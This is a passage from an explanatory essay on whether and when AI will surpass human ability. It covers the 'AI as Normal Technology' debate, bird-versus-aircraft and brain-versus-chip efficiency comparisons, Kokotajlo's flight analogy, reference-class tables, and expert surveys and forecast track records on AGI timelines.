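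These differences protect people's incomes more than their usefulness. A retired shareholder can live on dividends without improving the company's products, like the landlord who hires an expert to plan his rice. The protection is also uneven, since somebody with no savings who lives under a government he can't vote out is closer to the horse's position than a shareholder in a democracy is. Retraining helps only while people can do some task better or more cheaply than the machine.

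### The critics and the replies

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project (the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*), makes fun of the idea that machine intelligence can't meaningfully exceed human intelligence. It draws on a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses similar arguments to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a person. The parody argues that size has several dimensions, so nobody can say whether a long, thin snake is larger than a human. It adds that a person standing on a train is, in a sense, larger than either the person or the train alone. The group answers that a jumbo jet is still larger than a human.

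The joke about the train also shows a weakness in the test of joint performance, which counts any human contribution, however small. A person on the roof makes the combination taller, but not by much. Similarly, a chess partner who improved a program's results by one game in 10,000 would pass the test, but nobody would pay for the improvement.

An essay by oliviahelens makes the related complaint that Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is true by definition. If they define the human side as a person plus the best available AI, every improvement in AI also improves the human side, and AI can never win. The essay also disputes that speed explains the machines' victories, because slowness was not the main thing holding people back in predicting protein structures or proving theorems. This is partly right. Speed does let an AI try thousands of proofs, but the AI results of 2026 also depended on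 combining techniques from distant fields.

The AI Futures Project also sees no reason for performance to stop at the human level. The best person in a village is rarely the best in a city, and each generation of experts has beaten the last with new methods. A 2025 post in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, replies that this confirms their view. They think people do well because they master tools, and they never said that biology fixed human performance. On their view, an advance in AI can improve people's performance as well as that of machines.

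That answers the charge that they set a fixed biological limit, but not the complaint about the definition. Both sides can improve while the gap between them closes, as it did in chess. Narayanan has since put the issue more openly, as a race between people with AI and AI systems acting alone, and says that "we can ensure" people win. People could lose such a race, so evidence could refute this version of the claim. It is also partly a recommendation. He thinks a world in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be dystopian however well the AI behaved, and he wants laws to prevent it.

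Weston and Foerster, two researchers at Meta, propose a similar goal in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025). They recommend building AI to do research with people instead of improving itself, and expect this to be safer and easier to achieve. But a company that found its AI worked better alone would have a commercial reason to stop consulting people.

Other critics accept part of the theory. The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asks whether AI is normal. Kapoor and Narayanan report that he agrees with them that AI will affect jobs slowly, but disagrees about its dangers because new abilities can surprise even the developers. They reply that the arguments about jobs and dangers are separate, because a company has to reorganise before it can replace its staff and an attacker doesn't. To limit misuse, they rely instead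 on stronger defences throughout society. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, objects to the word "normal" because programmers used to be able to trace a computer's errors to their own instructions. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that they didn't mean "predictable", and that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *AI as Normal Technology* that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. They have therefore begun to test whether AI can do research without people. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents produced. The agents did badly at the open-ended part of research that Narayanan expects people to keep. The group plans to repeat the test regularly with newer models. If reviewers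 begin to accept the papers, the group could give the same problems to agents working with a researcher and see whether those papers are better.

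## What the record of tools can predict

Tests of today's AI agents can't show what later ones will do, so people often turn to history to look further ahead. Some compare evolution's designs with those of engineers who tried to do the same thing. Flight is the best-measured case.

### Albatrosses and airliners

AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares the energy that two animals and nine machines use in flight. The researchers began with the wandering albatross, the monarch butterfly and the Boeing 747-400, then looked for machines that use very little fuel. They used two measures. One is the distance a flyer covers per unit of energy. The other multiplies that distance by the flyer's mass, so a heavy aircraft gets credit for the weight it carries. These are the estimates for six of the eleven:

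| | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Gossamer Albatross (pedal-powered aircraft) | 0.19–0.46 | 2–4.6 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm (model aircraft) | 0.086–0.16 | 32 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 0.08–0.18 |

*Flights of wonder*, a post about the study, concludes that "Evolution mostly won." Ignoring mass, the monarch butterfly flies at least 3,000 times as far per unit of energy as the best machine, which crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel. The post estimates that a monarch can probably fly 100 km on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry. When mass is included, the 747 beats the butterfly, but the albatross beats the 747 by a factor of two to eight.

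The albatross owes much of its lead to the wind. In steady flight the energy goes into overcoming drag, so

mass × distance / energy = η(L/D)/g

where η is the share of the fuel's or food's energy that does useful work, L/D is the ratio of lift to drag, and g is 9.8 m/s². A 747 has a ratio of about 17 and an η of about 0.35, which gives 0.61, the middle of its range in the table. An albatross has a ratio of about 20, and its muscles turn at most a quarter of its food energy into work. Under its own power it should therefore manage about 0.5, slightly less than the 747.

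AI Impacts counted only the energy an albatross itself spends, but the bird gets most of the rest from differences in wind speed above the waves. The study didn't include sailplanes, which can also use the wind. In 2003 Klaus Ohlmann flew one about 3,000 km along the Andes. If we allow five litres of fuel for the launch and assume the aircraft weighed 800 kg, the flight achieved about 14 kg·m/J, more than four times the albatross's best figure.

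The result therefore depends on what we measure and which machines we include. Neither measure accounts for speed or cargo, which airlines sell. AI Impacts treats its findings as weak evidence about what engineers or evolution could achieve, because the sample is small and none of the flyers was designed purely to save energy. Still, the 747 shows that a machine can transform travel without being more efficient than the best animal.

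### Brains and chips

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Nvidia's B200, a chip that many AI companies use, draws about 1,000 watts and can do roughly 2 × 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. Nobody knows how much computing a brain does, so we can only compare their efficiency using estimates. In a 2020 report, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain, and his estimates based on how neurons work mostly ranged from 10^13 to 10^17. If the figure is 10^15, the brain gets about 20 times as much computing out of each joule as the chip does. At 10^17 it gets over 2,000 times as much, and at 10^13 the chip is more efficient.

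We can avoid that uncertainty by comparing the energy a machine and a brain need for the same piece of work. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 43 seconds. If a person needs ten minutes to write an equally good answer, the machine uses less energy. An agent that works for hours uses far more than a single prompt. A task that took 10,000 times as much energy as the median prompt would need 2.4 kilowatt-hours, or five days of a brain's supply, though the electricity would still cost well under a dollar in most places.

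Brains use far less energy to learn than AI models do. Meta reported that training the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model in 2024 took 30.8 million chip-hours on chips rated at 700 watts, which comes to about 22 gigawatt-hours. That is roughly 6,000 times the 3.5 megawatt-hours or so that a brain uses by the age of 20. But Meta had to train the model only once, and anybody can copy the result, whereas each person has to learn separately.

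### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that the brain's complexity and efficiency are almost no evidence that human-level AI is a long way off. He imagines a debate between someone who thinks that large enough neural networks will soon do what brains do and a sceptic who lists features of brains that networks lack, such as the ability to grow new neurons. He then rewrites the debate as one about flying machines in the late 1800s, when a sceptic could have pointed out that no machine grew feathers and that nobody understood how birds soared.

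He mainly argues that evolution would have produced an intricate brain whether or not a simple design could do the same job. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and could not fit through the birth canal, so clever shortcuts were useful. An animal that took ten times as long to learn would often die first, so it needed instincts. Evolution was already testing millions of individuals over millions of generations, so finding elaborate improvements took little extra work. He adds that much of the brain's complexity may exist to make people want things that help them reproduce, and may have little to do with ability.

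The argument is easier to check in terms of probability. If E is the fact that brains are complex and efficient, then

odds that AI is easy, given E = prior odds × P(E | easy) / P(E | hard)

Suppose E had a 95% chance of being true if AI is easy and a 99% chance if it is hard. Someone who began with even odds would, after learning E, put the chance that AI is easy at 49%, which is almost unchanged. A sceptic has to show both that AI needs some particular property of the brain and that engineers won't find it soon.

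Kokotajlo uses flight as evidence that a machine can do without most of an animal's properties. He and his research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, who collected the power and weight of early engines, found that engines matched bird muscle in power per kilogram at about the time the Wright brothers flew. Kokotajlo concludes that engine power determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, while insight and experiment determined who invented it. Engineers didn't need to copy flapping, which turned out to be very hard. The first human-powered aircraft to keep itself up by flapping flew in 2010, for less than 20 seconds.

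In 1903, Samuel Langley's engine produced more than four times the power of the Wrights' engine for a similar weight, but his aircraft fell into the Potomac River nine days before theirs flew. A good engine wasn't enough, though the episode fits the claim about the decade. A bigger problem is that Kokotajlo already knew the date of the Wrights' flight. He had his hunch about engines before he saw the data, but a forecaster in 1880 would have had to choose the right quantity without knowing the answer.

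For AI, the optimist in Kokotajlo's imagined debate bases a forecast on the size of the network and the length of its training. Once developers can train a network as large as a brain for as long as a human lifetime, the optimist expects human-level AI to need only a few more years of working out details. Kokotajlo defends this forecast against common objections without adopting it. The forecast is hard to refute because he deliberately left "size" and "training time" vague. If the measure is total computation, developers have already passed this point. A brain doing 10^15 operations a second for 30 years does about 10^24 in total, and Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 to train Llama 3.1. If the measure is the number of connections, developers are still far short, because the model has 405 billion weights and a brain has perhaps a thousand times as many connections.

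He tries out the sceptic's best argument himself, that people learn from much less data than machines do. Llama 3.1 learned from about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as many words as a child has met by the early teens. He suggests that a slow learner might never get enough experience of running a company or leading an army before the world changed. He isn't convinced, partly because he made up the supporting claims to see what a good argument would look like. The mathematical results of 2026 show that a machine can learn very inefficiently and still prove theorems that no person could. But a proof checker can generate endless practice in mathematics, and nothing similar exists for running a charity, so this version of the objection could still hold.

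Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence and asks for a study of other cases where engineers copied nature's work. The few obvious cases give mixed results. In 1954, the first silicon solar cells already captured a larger share of sunlight than most crops do. In 1982, surgeons implanted the first artificial heart meant to be permanent, but most patients who receive an artificial heart today still use it while they wait for a transplant.

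### Aircraft are not general birds

Aircraft outperform birds at a few things but can't do the other things birds do. *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs*, a satire written partly by the language model GPT-3, mocks people who think this limitation matters. It complains that no plane has ever thrown a live goat off a cliff, as eagles do, and advises birds to protect their careers by investing in their children's education.

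People wanted flying machines that could cross oceans, not ones that could do everything a bird does, and that one narrow ability was enough to change travel and war. If AI is like flight in this respect, it could change the world without matching people at everything. Even the jobs that birds did for people went to several different machines, some of which can't fly. The Swiss army kept carrier pigeons until the 1990s, by which time radio had made them redundant.

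But flight is a poor example for the satire to use, because the conclusion at issue is that machines will surpass people in *general* intelligence. Engineers have built airliners, helicopters, gliders and drones, yet after more than 120 years no single aircraft does everything a crow does. If AI followed the same pattern, we would have many superb specialised programs and no general one. Today's AI has already departed from that pattern, since the same model can draft a contract and prove a theorem. That is a good reason to expect more general machines, but the evidence comes from AI rather than aviation.

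Flight is also more clearly defined than intelligence. Banerjee (2025), in *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, mostly approves of the analogy between the two and concludes that AI need not think like people. But he warns that flight obeys well-understood physical laws, whereas intelligence is tied to goals, values and contexts. The Wrights could measure a small wing's lift in a wind tunnel, but nobody can measure how much one component adds to general intelligence.

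This difference is real, but it has slowed AI developers less than one might expect. They can measure a network's error in predicting the next word, and reducing that error has improved many other abilities at once. Definitions matter more for deciding when machines surpass people. People first flew in 1783, when two Frenchmen crossed Paris in a hot-air balloon, or in 1903, if balloons don't count. People will probably have similar arguments about general intelligence.

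### The tools missing from the list

Telescopes, engines and aircraft come to mind because they worked so well. A longer list would include abilities that took machines a long time to match, and some they haven't matched yet. The dates here are rough, and a different choice of "first serious machine" would move several of them by decades:

| Ability | First serious machine | Passed the best unaided people | Wait in years |
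|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing distant detail | telescope, 1608 | 1608 | 0 |
| Travelling fast on land | steam locomotive, 1804 | 1829 | 25 |
| Arithmetic | Pascal's calculator, 1642 | about 1946 | about 300 |
| Chess | 1950s programs | 1997–2005 | about 50 |
| Go | 1968 program | 2016–2017 | about 50 |
| Running 100 metres on two legs | ASIMO, 2005 | 2026 | 21 |
| Solving open problems in mathematics | Logic Theorist, 1956 | 2026 | 70 |
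| Forecasting events | language models, about 2022 | roughly level in 2026 | 4 so far |
| Identifying smells outside a laboratory | electronic nose, 1982 | not yet | 44 so far |
| Handling cloth in unfamiliar homes | towel-folding robot, 2010 | not yet | 16 so far |

People and machines are now so close at forecasting that it's hard to say which is better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead that could easily be luck. Four of the professionals still outranked every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. He is less sure about other kinds, such as how an election result would change the chance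 of a stock market crash.

The table can support very different predictions. One old rule for estimating the chance that the next case succeeds, due to Laplace, is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

where s is the number of successes in n past cases. If we count only the seven abilities where machines have clearly passed people, as a list of famous tools does, the rule gives 8/9, or 89%. Counting all ten gives 8/12, or 67%. We could instead ask how often engineers have built one machine to match a living thing across its whole range. They have not built a general flyer, an all-round hand or a single machine that beats people at every physical task, so with no successes in three cases the rule gives 20%.

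These percentages depend mostly on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable. They aren't serious forecasts, because the cases aren't independent and machines may still surpass people where they haven't yet.

Predicted dates are even less stable. The median of the seven completed waits is about 50 years, so if general-purpose AI began with GPT-3 in 2020, the predicted date is about 2070. Using only the three physical and sensory abilities, the median is 21 years and the predicted date is 2041. But researchers were already trying to build machines with general intelligence by 1956, and a 50-year wait from then would have ended in 2006.

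Recent AI is another reference class, and it changes much faster. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and Rader, 2026) lists abilities in which leading systems passed human experts between 2023 and 2026, including graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and structured medical diagnosis. All are bounded tasks with answers that someone can mark. The July paper also names areas where people were still well ahead, such as long projects, physical action and "genuinely novel problems". Within four months, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Lists of what machines can't do also go out of date, and by late 2026 they could do so within months.

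### Asking the experts

A forecaster can be confident that machines will surpass people but have little idea when. Surveys often combine the questions of whether and when, and their results depend heavily on the wording.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled experts a few years before today's language models. The median answer gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that Americans surveyed in 2018 put the 50% date at 2026. It also cites a study from that year in which the median AI expert said 2061 and the median reader of a news article about AI said 2039. High-level machine intelligence has not yet arrived in 2026, so the American public's date looks too early.

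AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 according to its *FAQ*. The surveys ask about two similar-sounding milestones. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, unaided, "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour means that for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, the estimates gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

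A machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, yet the dates for the two are 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the gap to full automation also requiring companies to adopt the technology, but the definition covers only whether machines *could* be built. A more likely explanation is that people picture a clever program when they read "task" and a plumber or a priest when they read "occupation".

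The date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts must fit a complete curve to each respondent's pairs before merging the curves. If three people give chances of 10%, 20% and 90% for the same year, the mean is 40% and the median is 20%. Both are reasonable summaries, but they can produce headline dates many years apart.

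Even so, the forecasts are clearly moving earlier. The 2023 survey's date of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that expectations moved earlier again in the 2024 survey.

A newer panel separates whether from when. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AGI. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a system had to meet two conditions:

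- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance that it would come before 2039 and a 25% chance that it would come after 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

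Combining the two answers gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance reaches 50% only in about 2057, so it would be a mistake to quote 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. These figures are approximate, because medians from different people don't strictly multiply. The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which isn't quite the same as what will be true. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* criticised how the institute had reported an earlier question that depended on the panel's own judgement, and the institute revised its report.

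Six months after that survey, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows the work. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than employ the best people in the world without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given an even chance of this happening before 2029.

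The 2027 and 2050 forecasts are 23 years apart partly because they use different definitions. The first requires excellence only at AI research, while the panel's standard covers all non-physical occupations. Who answered also matters, because the panel was broad, while Lifland and colleagues are a small group who have argued for years that AI is moving fast. They changed their minds mainly because of METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, and much of the evidence for that estimate is still secret.

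### Eighteen months of forecasts

Forecasts for 2050 can't be scored yet, but many for 2025 and 2026 can. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, went through 18 months of them, including his own:

| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
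| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
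| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months". His own forecasts for both benchmarks in the table were higher than most but still far too low.

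AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everybody. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report from the institute's panel, puts the median expert forecast at a 60% chance that AI will solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a comparable result by the end of 2027 at 7%. For software, the institute asked the panel in spring 2026 how long a task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median answers were between 3 and 4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result already in that range, 3 hours and 6 minutes.

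Todd explains two of his own mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a model that scores 4% may be much closer to being useful than it looks.

Earlier surveys had made the same kind of error. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, researchers in 2022 expected AI to be unable to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Subject expertise hasn't reliably made forecasts more accurate. In a tournament that began in 2022, 169 people made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025,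 according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Enthusiasts did worse in another set of forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest public predictions about AI", and four of the five it had settled by September were wrong. The wrong ones include Hinton's prediction about radiologists and a prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The only correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics Olympiad. Five predictions are a small sample, and loud predictions tend to be extreme, but the results roughly fit Todd's view that company leaders expect progress a little sooner than it happens.

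Forecasters also did much better on the economy than on mathematics. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This makes it hard to know how far to correct the long-range dates. In August 2025 Todd expected models to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and they reached 94% in about a quarter of that time. The same correction would move the panel's date of 2050 to about 2032, while one based on GDP would leave it unchanged. Neither record is an obvious guide for robots that do housework, where Figure's machines were still failing 44% of their trials in September.
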